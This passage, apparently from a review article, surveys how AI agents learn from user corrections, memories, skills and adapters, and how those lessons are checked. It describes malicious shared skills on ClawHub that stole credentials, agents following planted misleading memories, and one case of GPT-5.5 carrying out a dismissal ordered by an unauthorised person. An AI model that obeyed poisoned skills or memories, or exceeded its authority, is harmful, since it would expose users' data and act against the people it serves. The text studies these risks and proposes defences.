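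Preferences about how an assistant should behave depend especially on context. Someone may be happy for it to send routine work emails unprompted but want to approve every message to family. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users, based on disguised characters from two television comedies, for 99 sessions each. The users never stated these preferences outright and only reacted to what the assistant did. Three retrieval-based memory systems did no better than having no memory. An assistant that kept notes in files chose the right behaviour more often, but it also applied work preferences to personal matters and personal preferences to work.

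### When an approved answer misleads

Agents can also save a whole piece of corrected work as an example. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) examined whether such examples help with the next task. An agent failed a task, then revised its work with feedback until the work was accepted. A fresh agent then attempted a related task with a record of the failed attempt, a record that included the repair, or no record. The study used 100 task pairs from each of two benchmarks, ThinkingBox and APEX.

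| What the fresh agent had | ThinkingBox: insurance and consulting | APEX: banking, law and consulting |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 42% | 47% |
| Failed attempt | 23% | 45% |
| Failed attempt and its repair | 67% | 45% |
| Skill written from the repaired work | 64% | 45% |

On ThinkingBox, the agent succeeded on 23% of tasks with only the record of its failed attempt and on 67% with the repair. This gap exaggerates the benefit of remembering the repair. The agent succeeded on 46 tasks with the repair that it had failed with only the failure record. It had already succeeded on 22 of those with no record, so the repair only undid the damage from remembering the failure on those tasks.

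The ThinkingBox tasks shared a procedure that carried over well. An agent had to open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket, whatever it decided about the customer. Violations of this procedure fell from 55 to 2 when the full record included the repair. The APEX tasks depended more on choices specific to each case, such as which version of a spreadsheet to use, and corrected experience didn't help overall.

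In one APEX case, a correction led an agent to the wrong answer on a later task. In the first task, the user had accepted a valuation based on full-year discounting, which treats each year's cash as arriving at the end of the year. The second request asked for mid-year discounting. An agent with a skill from the repaired work calculated both versions, then chose the full-year one, which was marked as approved in its notes. Agents with no record, or with a record of only the failed attempt, got the answer right. The first agent had treated a choice accepted for one client as a rule for the next. A note that records why a choice was right, or which request it answered, would give the agent a better chance of noticing the difference.

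### Following a memory that is wrong

Agents tend to follow a misleading memory immediately. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents plausible advice that was wrong for the task. Five models acted on it at the first step in 63% to 72% of the cases where the researchers could judge this. Agents that were led off their usual path by the advice returned to it in only 7% to 15% of runs.

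Stronger models followed the advice about as often as weaker ones, but their success rates fell more when they did. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, its success rate was 49.0% without the memory and 23.5% with it. For the small Gemma-4-E4B, the rates were 23.4% and 21.3%. The small model usually failed these tasks even without the memory, so bad advice could not lower its success rate much. The tasks had been selected as ones where memory was known to affect the result, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on a second set that they had not selected this way.

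Warning the agent to verify memories before acting reduced the harm from wrong advice by 17.2 percentage points, but also reduced the gain from good advice by 11.0 points. Another approach is to let the agent try the task without the memory first and provide the memory only if it fails. With good advice, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate to 50.6% on one benchmark, compared with 41.6% when the advice was always present and 40.3% without it. On the other benchmark, providing advice only after a failure worked about as well as always providing it. The method requires a reliable way to detect failure and a task that the agent can safely attempt twice.

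### Mistakes that come back after deletion

An AI system can relearn a wrong rule after someone deletes it. Suppose the expenses assistant wrongly concludes that it must split any claim over £100 into two, and does so for a month. Someone then deletes the rule but not the records of that month's claims. When the assistant next looks through its records for lessons, it finds dozens of split claims that the finance team paid and infers the same rule again.

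Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They compared agents that stored lessons inferred from their own work with agents that kept only records of their actions and the results. The second group wrote new guidance for a task when it seemed useful and discarded it afterwards.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
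| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four comparisons, though the gain was small where the agent already succeeded nearly every time. The results don't prove that error reproduction caused the difference, since stored rules can also mislead an agent directly. The researchers' only evidence for the cycle itself is associations between earlier and later rules. Keeping records doesn't fully prevent the cycle, because an agent can still copy a mistake from a record.

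These agents inferred the lessons themselves, so the study doesn't justify discarding a user's explicit corrections. It does suggest keeping those corrections separate from the agent's inferences, so that the agent doesn't give its guess about a pattern the same weight as something the user said.

When a user tells an agent something false, taking it back in conversation may not be enough to prevent later errors. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examined false claims that agents had saved to their notes. Asking the agent to edit the notes worked better than telling it that the claim was wrong. Two messages about editing the notes cut later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one harness and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. Even then, about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes in some form.

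### Lessons in the model's weights

A lesson stored in the model's weights takes up no context and needs no search. But the model uses the same weights for everything else, so training can make the lesson affect tasks it wasn't meant for. *RLVF* (2024) found that when existing methods trained a model to follow a piece of verbal feedback, the model also followed it on prompts where it didn't apply. The better the model learned the feedback, the more it misapplied it, although a modified method greatly reduced the problem. Training can also damage the model's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

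In *SkillGym*, Ge, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training on a large scale. They converted human-written skills into 2,756 practice tasks with automatic checks and collected 8,364 successful attempts by other models. They then trained all the language-model weights of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on these attempts, using 16 high-end GPUs. The scores below are on SkillsBench, with Claude Code as the harness.

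| Model | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.1% | 23.3% |
| After training | 26.8% | 51.5% |

After training, the model did better without skill files than it had with them before. It also gained far more from reading them than it used to, so the training did not replace written instructions. It is less clear how much the model absorbed from the original skills, because the other model had explicitly used the skill behind the task in only 37% of the successful attempts. Part of the gain probably came from general practice at long tasks.

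Training on attempts from two teacher models improved the model's results on command-line tasks, but its professional documents were worse than when it was trained on the better teacher alone. Ge and colleagues measured only these kinds of agent work, so we can't tell from their results whether the model forgot anything else.

This is far too much work for one correction. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Direction, a method that requires less work and stores each lesson in a separate adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the adapter is loaded. When the agent fails a task, it reviews what it did, writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour, trains an adapter on them and retries the task. It can reuse the adapter later if it fails a task with a similar description. For a model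 with 27 billion weights, each adapter takes up about 85 MB and trains in about a minute and a half on one high-end GPU, not counting the time to write the examples.

Self-Direction raised success from 38.8% to 55.8% on GAIA (a set of research questions), from 51.7% to 65.5% on command-line tasks, and from 64.4% to 73.3% on office-style workflows. Some of the gain comes from extra attempts. On GAIA, giving the unmodified model three tries added 10.9 points, compared with 17.0 for Self-Direction.

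A fairer test allowed up to two attempts with either method each time the agent faced a task. The researchers took 185 tasks from the three benchmarks that the agent had previously got wrong and had it face each one three times. With ordinary retrying, the agent solved 42 tasks at the first encounter, and 18 of those (42.9%) stayed solved through the third. With Self-Direction, it solved 52, and 35 of those (67.3%) stayed solved. Corrections therefore lasted better with Self-Direction, but the agent still failed to solve 150 of the 185 tasks reliably.

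Scope is still a problem because the agent has to choose the right adapter. Loading one meant for a different kind of task made performance worse than using the unmodified model. Self-Direction limits this risk by using the unmodified model for the first attempt and adding an adapter only after a failure. Some lessons did transfer to later tasks. With a collection of at most three adapters, the success rate on a series of 165 GAIA tasks rose from 36.4% to 52.7%.

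Because the original weights never change, a new lesson can't overwrite the model's abilities or an earlier adapter. But an adapter works only with the model it modifies, so the agent loses its lessons when the user switches to a newer model. The user can keep using written rules with the new model. An adapter is also a file of numbers, so the person who made the correction can't read it to see what the agent learned.

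## How can a teacher check the lesson, and who should be allowed to teach?

When a user can't read what an agent has learned, as with an adapter, they have to judge the lesson by what the agent does. A single correct result is weak evidence that the agent learned the right rule, because a wrong rule can produce the same result.

### Two rules, one result

Suppose the office worker has a £740 claim for a trip to Paris and tells her expenses assistant, "This one goes to the finance director." At her company, the director approves any claim over £500, but the assistant wrongly infers that the director approves claims for foreign travel. It sends the Paris claim to the director, so the lesson seems to have worked.

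| Claim | "Over £500" (right) | "Foreign travel" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, £740 | Director | Director |
| Madrid, £900 | Director | Director |
| Leeds, £620 | Director | Line manager |
| Dublin, £180 | Line manager | Director |

The assistant's successes on the Paris and Madrid claims don't help her tell which rule it learned, because both rules predict them. The Leeds or Dublin claim would reveal the mistake. She can therefore learn more from one well-chosen case than from a dozen that resemble the original lesson, but to choose it she has to imagine how the assistant might have misunderstood her. She should also run it more than once, since a language-model agent can have the right rule and fail to follow it.

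### Four ways to check

Testing isn't her only option, and each kind of check can miss something.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stored procedure | The words "foreign travel" where "over £500" should be | Whether the agent will follow the procedure |
| Ask the agent to restate the lesson | A misunderstanding, before it causes a mistake | A difference between the agent's account and its behaviour |
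| Test it on new cases | The wrong approver for the Leeds claim | Mistakes on kinds of claim she didn't test |
| Compare versions after a change | A claim that went right before the change and wrong after it | Mistakes that both versions make |

Reading the stored procedure works best when ordinary code runs it, as with VAL's task tree, because the agent will then take the steps the user reads. A language model's account of its own behaviour is separate text, and the model's later actions may not match it. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* that people can verify a fixed workflow before using it, but can only partly verify a skill.

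A tree can be easy to read and still mislead the teacher. VAL's cooking procedure lacks the condition that the cook's hands must be empty, but nothing in the tree shows the user that it is missing. A language model chooses the names in the tree, so a step called "cook" may do less than its name suggests. The tree also can't show whether the teacher had the right goal, and a very long tree is hard to check by eye.

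Asking the agent to restate the lesson is easier for the teacher. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough version, in which a second language model audits the agent's code, prompts, tools, test results and sample runs, then describes in plain language what the system does. An expert compares this description with the original specification to find missing functions or behaviour that nobody asked for. The auditor draws on more evidence than the agent's own account, but the paper leaves open how to measure the description's accuracy.

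The benefits of testing are better documented. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of systems that build and revise their own skills, describes one system that passed 71.1% of SkillsBench tasks when a model checked its new skills and 41.1% when none did. Another system judges each new skill by its net effect, counting both the failures it fixes and the new ones it causes. The survey also cites a test of 49 public software-engineering skills in which 39 brought no improvement and three made results worse, so a skill that reads well may still be useless.

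### SkillLens: comparing versions of a skill

For *SkillLens*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed two students and three engineers who create or maintain skills. Three difficulties emerged from the interviews. Developers couldn't easily see which skills were involved in which errors, so they didn't know where to look first. To understand an error, they had to piece together information from the skill's text, the record of the run and the final output. They also had to compare each revision with the previous run, because a change that fixed one case could break others. One participant found language models useful for summarising the records but still wanted to check the models' explanations against the original cases.

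The SkillLens tool brings this evidence together in four linked views. The first shows how the success rate changed between versions and which cases went from right to wrong or the reverse. The second groups these cases by the skills the agent used and suggests explanations, which the developer can correct. The third shows the changes to the skill, the agent's actions and both outputs for a single case. In the fourth, the developer edits a proposed revision and tests it on a sample of cases or on all of them, or repeats the test several times to help separate the revision's effect from chance.

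In the user study, 20 people with relevant technical experience received eight versions of a web-search skill and the results on 100 questions. They had 40 minutes to pick a change worth investigating, revise the skill, run it again and decide whether to keep the revision. Half used SkillLens, and the other half used tables, raw records and a chat-based assistant.

| Measure | SkillLens | Comparison group |
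|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median time for those who finished | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Got the top score for their evidence | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Felt confident that the evidence supported their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 70.0 | 47.25 |

SkillLens users also reported less mental effort and time pressure. They checked whether a revision had helped or harmed other cases before keeping it. Several people in the comparison group kept a revision because it fixed the case they were looking at, even though a larger pattern of errors remained. Yan and colleagues stress that "this case improved" is a much weaker conclusion than "this skill generalizes better", which needs evidence from other cases or repeated runs.

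The study didn't show that SkillLens users ended up with better skills. They were far more confident than the comparison group, but the researchers rated their evidence only slightly higher. A clear display may make people surer of an explanation without making the explanation much more accurate, or the comparison group may have been too cautious. The participants also had 100 test cases ready to use, which the office worker wouldn't have.

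### Agent Gym: testing a correction before it takes effect

When an agent makes a mistake at work, the person who notices it usually has to describe it to an engineer, who then changes the agent. Omran and colleagues at Google Cloud designed Agent Gym to let that person correct the agent's work directly. An expert reviews a case and explains in plain language what should have happened. A language model turns the explanation into a rule with exact conditions, such as a supplier's name or an amount above some limit, and a correction to apply when all the conditions hold. Ordinary code checks the conditions. The system leaves the agent unchanged and applies the correction to its output, keeping the original output alongside.

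Before the expert approves a rule, the system tests it in three steps:

1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It checks that the rule matches the case that prompted it. If not, the language model broadens the conditions.
3. It runs the conditions on a sample of other cases. If the rule also matches some of those, the model narrows it, for instance by adding a supplier or a range of amounts.

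If unwanted matches remain after three attempts, the system shows the expert the rule with a warning. It records who approved each rule, when, and for which cases, and backs up the existing rules before every change.

Code runs this sequence, so the language model can't skip a step. TellOnce also tests its checks before using them, but it uses invented examples, whereas Agent Gym uses real past cases. Still, Omran and colleagues overstate what the process can do when they claim it guarantees a rule's correctness. The tests show when a rule would apply, not whether its correction is right, and a sample may leave out the case that would cause trouble.

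Narrowing can also make a good rule worse. Suppose the records contain several claims over £500 that the assistant sent to the wrong person. The correct rule should match all of them. If the system treats those matches as unwanted, it may narrow the rule to large claims for Paris. That rule would pass the tests but fail on the Leeds claim, so the expert should check the other matching cases before deciding a rule is too broad. Omran and colleagues have released a working version for processing invoices, but no figures on how much it improves an agent's accuracy.

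Agent Gym also limits what each person can teach. An expert can add correction rules, but several people, including administrators, must approve permanent changes to the main rulebook or the agent.

### When the teacher means harm

In 2017, Laird and colleagues assumed a well-meaning instructor but warned that some people would deliberately teach agents harmful things. They cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users got it to post offensive messages.

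Testing an agent before release can't fully prevent malicious teaching, because an ITL agent is meant to learn things later that its developers didn't anticipate. Laird and colleagues also distinguished malicious teaching from ordinary hacking. A malicious teacher doesn't need to break into the system, because it was built to accept instruction.

Public skill collections have made the problem more pressing, because anyone who installs a skill from one lets a stranger teach their agent, and the skill may include programs that the agent will run.

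### How many shared skills are unsafe?

Estimates of how many skills are unsafe vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports that about one in four of them had a security weakness and about one in twenty showed signs of malicious intent. A weakness can be an honest mistake, so the first figure may include skills whose authors meant no harm.

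Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign against ClawHub, the public collection of skills for the OpenClaw agent. Security researchers identified 1,184 malicious skills, and a single account had published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency.

Automatic scanners produce many false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on a second marketplace and 6% on a third. When the researchers compared 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects they came from, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A skill for managing servers, for example, has a good reason to run system commands. But a skill can fit its project and still be unsafe, and the 0.52% covers only flagged skills with a project to compare, not all skills.

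Scanners also miss problems. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. Two people with security experience then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanners had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that these reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers would also have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates come from a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so they may not hold for the whole collection.

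Other users provide little extra scrutiny. In June 2026, 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills had no stars or comments. Of those the researchers could analyse, 85% contained text that suggested privileged access, most often running commands or using the network.

### Defences for shared skills

The proposed defences fall under provenance, permissions, review and isolation. Provenance is the record of where a skill came from. Jiang and colleagues recommend that authors sign their skills cryptographically, so that users can check who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it. Users are also safer staying on a version they have checked, because an automatic update could replace a safe skill with a harmful one. A signature can't show whether the author is honest or competent.

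Permissions limit what a skill can do. In *SkillGuard* (2026), each skill comes with a list of the abilities it may need, much like a phone app, and software enforces the limits while the agent works. The expense skill might have permission to read receipts and save drafts, but not to send email. Badhe and colleagues express the basic condition as

*T*<sub>skill</sub> ⊆ *T*<sub>permitted</sub>

where *T*<sub>skill</sub> is the set of tools the skill declares and *T*<sub>permitted</sub> is the set allowed in the current situation. The skill may start only if every tool in the first set is also in the second. An incomplete declaration would defeat this test, so the software also has to block undeclared actions during the run. The existing skill format doesn't require a complete declaration. Its optional list names tools approved in advance, as *Beyond Maliciousness* points out.

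Jiang and colleagues combine review with isolation in four levels of trust. At the first level, an agent sees only an unfamiliar skill's name and description. At the second, it can read the instructions. At the third, it can act on them, but only with the user's approval for each action or in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. At the fourth, it can act alone within fixed limits. A skill moves up by behaving reliably and moves down after a single violation. Separate software should block actions even at the reading level, because instructions in a model's context can influence how it uses its other tools.

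Xiong and Zhang argue that none of these layers can replace the others. For instance, permissions could stop the expense skill from emailing the payroll file, but not from giving the agent the wrong cost code. Someone has to test the procedure to catch that error.

### Agents that decline an instruction

An agent could also refuse some instructions itself. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, set out five conditions for a robot to accept an order:

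1. **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it now, given its other goals.
4. **Social role:** its relationship to the person obliges it to do what they ask.
5. **Permissibility:** the task doesn't violate a norm, such as a rule against causing harm.

Researchers built a basic ability to refuse instructions and explain why into the DIARC robot architecture. In one demonstration, a person told a small robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot refused and explained that there was no support ahead. The person promised to catch it and repeated the order, and the robot walked. Because the robot had given its reason, the person could address the problem. But the robot relied on a promise from the same person who wanted it to move, and an agent that accepts every such promise would be easy to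 talk into something harmful.

The first condition is more complicated for an agent that can learn, because not knowing how to do a task is no longer enough reason to refuse it. Briggs and Scheutz note that the robot should also consider whether it can learn the task, from whom, and how long that would take. Learning also allows time to pass between the instruction and the action, so a rule that looks harmless when the office worker teaches it could cause damage months later in a situation she didn't foresee. It therefore makes sense for an agent to check the conditions when it learns a procedure and again each time it uses it.

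Some refusals are mistakes, so *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers when a user should be able to overrule one.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
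| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The machine has more important work, or another agent should do it | In an emergency |

To overrule a refusal, the user would have to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. Surprisingly, Slavkovik and colleagues would also let users overrule refusals of illegal and unethical tasks. They reason that machines are tools for carrying out a person's will, so someone who understands the violation and takes responsibility should be able to insist. One of their own examples shows the weakness of this argument. An assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral, but the user accepting liability wouldn't protect the people who receive them. The case fits better under danger to others, where they allow no override. They haven't tested their proposed scheme.

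How an agent refuses also matters. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) cites earlier evidence that people like a robot less when the politeness of its refusal doesn't suit the seriousness of the problem. An agent can also offer an alternative when it refuses. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that can't safely lift an overloaded crate offers to fetch a dolly. Similarly, the expenses assistant could decline to submit a doubtful claim but offer to save it as a draft.

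### When two legitimate teachers disagree

Refusing doesn't help much when two acceptable instructions contradict each other. Suppose the office worker's manager and a finance officer are both entitled to instruct the assistant. The manager teaches it to charge client lunches to the client, and the finance officer teaches it to file them under entertainment.

Ranking teachers doesn't resolve conflicts between teachers of equal rank. Briggs and Scheutz's robot obeys supervisors on ordinary matters but accepts some goals only from administrators. Under its rules, holding the right role is enough to create an obligation, so two supervisors who want opposite things create two obligations, and the rules don't determine which comes first. Skill collections have a similar problem when several skills fit a request. Current systems choose by textual similarity or leave the choice to the model, and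 Jiang and colleagues describe a principled way to resolve such conflicts as an open problem. How the assistant files a lunch expense could then depend on the wording of the request, regardless of who is responsible for cost codes.

Letting the newest rule override older ones works when a single teacher changes their mind, but two teachers could keep overwriting each other's rules without knowing it. Agent Gym checks whether a new rule overlaps with existing ones before saving it, and allows only one rule to apply to any given part of a case. This prevents contradictory edits, but it doesn't determine which teacher is right.

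To do better, an agent has to remember who taught it each rule. The robot in *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) keeps track of who gave a command, and a user can teach it to refuse orders from a particular person. A company would also need to divide authority by subject, so that the finance officer decides on cost codes and the manager decides which client a meeting was for. The agent can't work out this division from the conversation alone. Even a written rule may not be enough, as when GPT-5.5 carried out a dismissal ordered by someone the company handbook didn't authorise.

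When a decision matters, the assistant should therefore show both teachers the conflicting rules before it acts on either. They may find that they don't disagree. For example, the manager may have meant lunches that the client had agreed to pay for, while the finance officer meant all other lunches.
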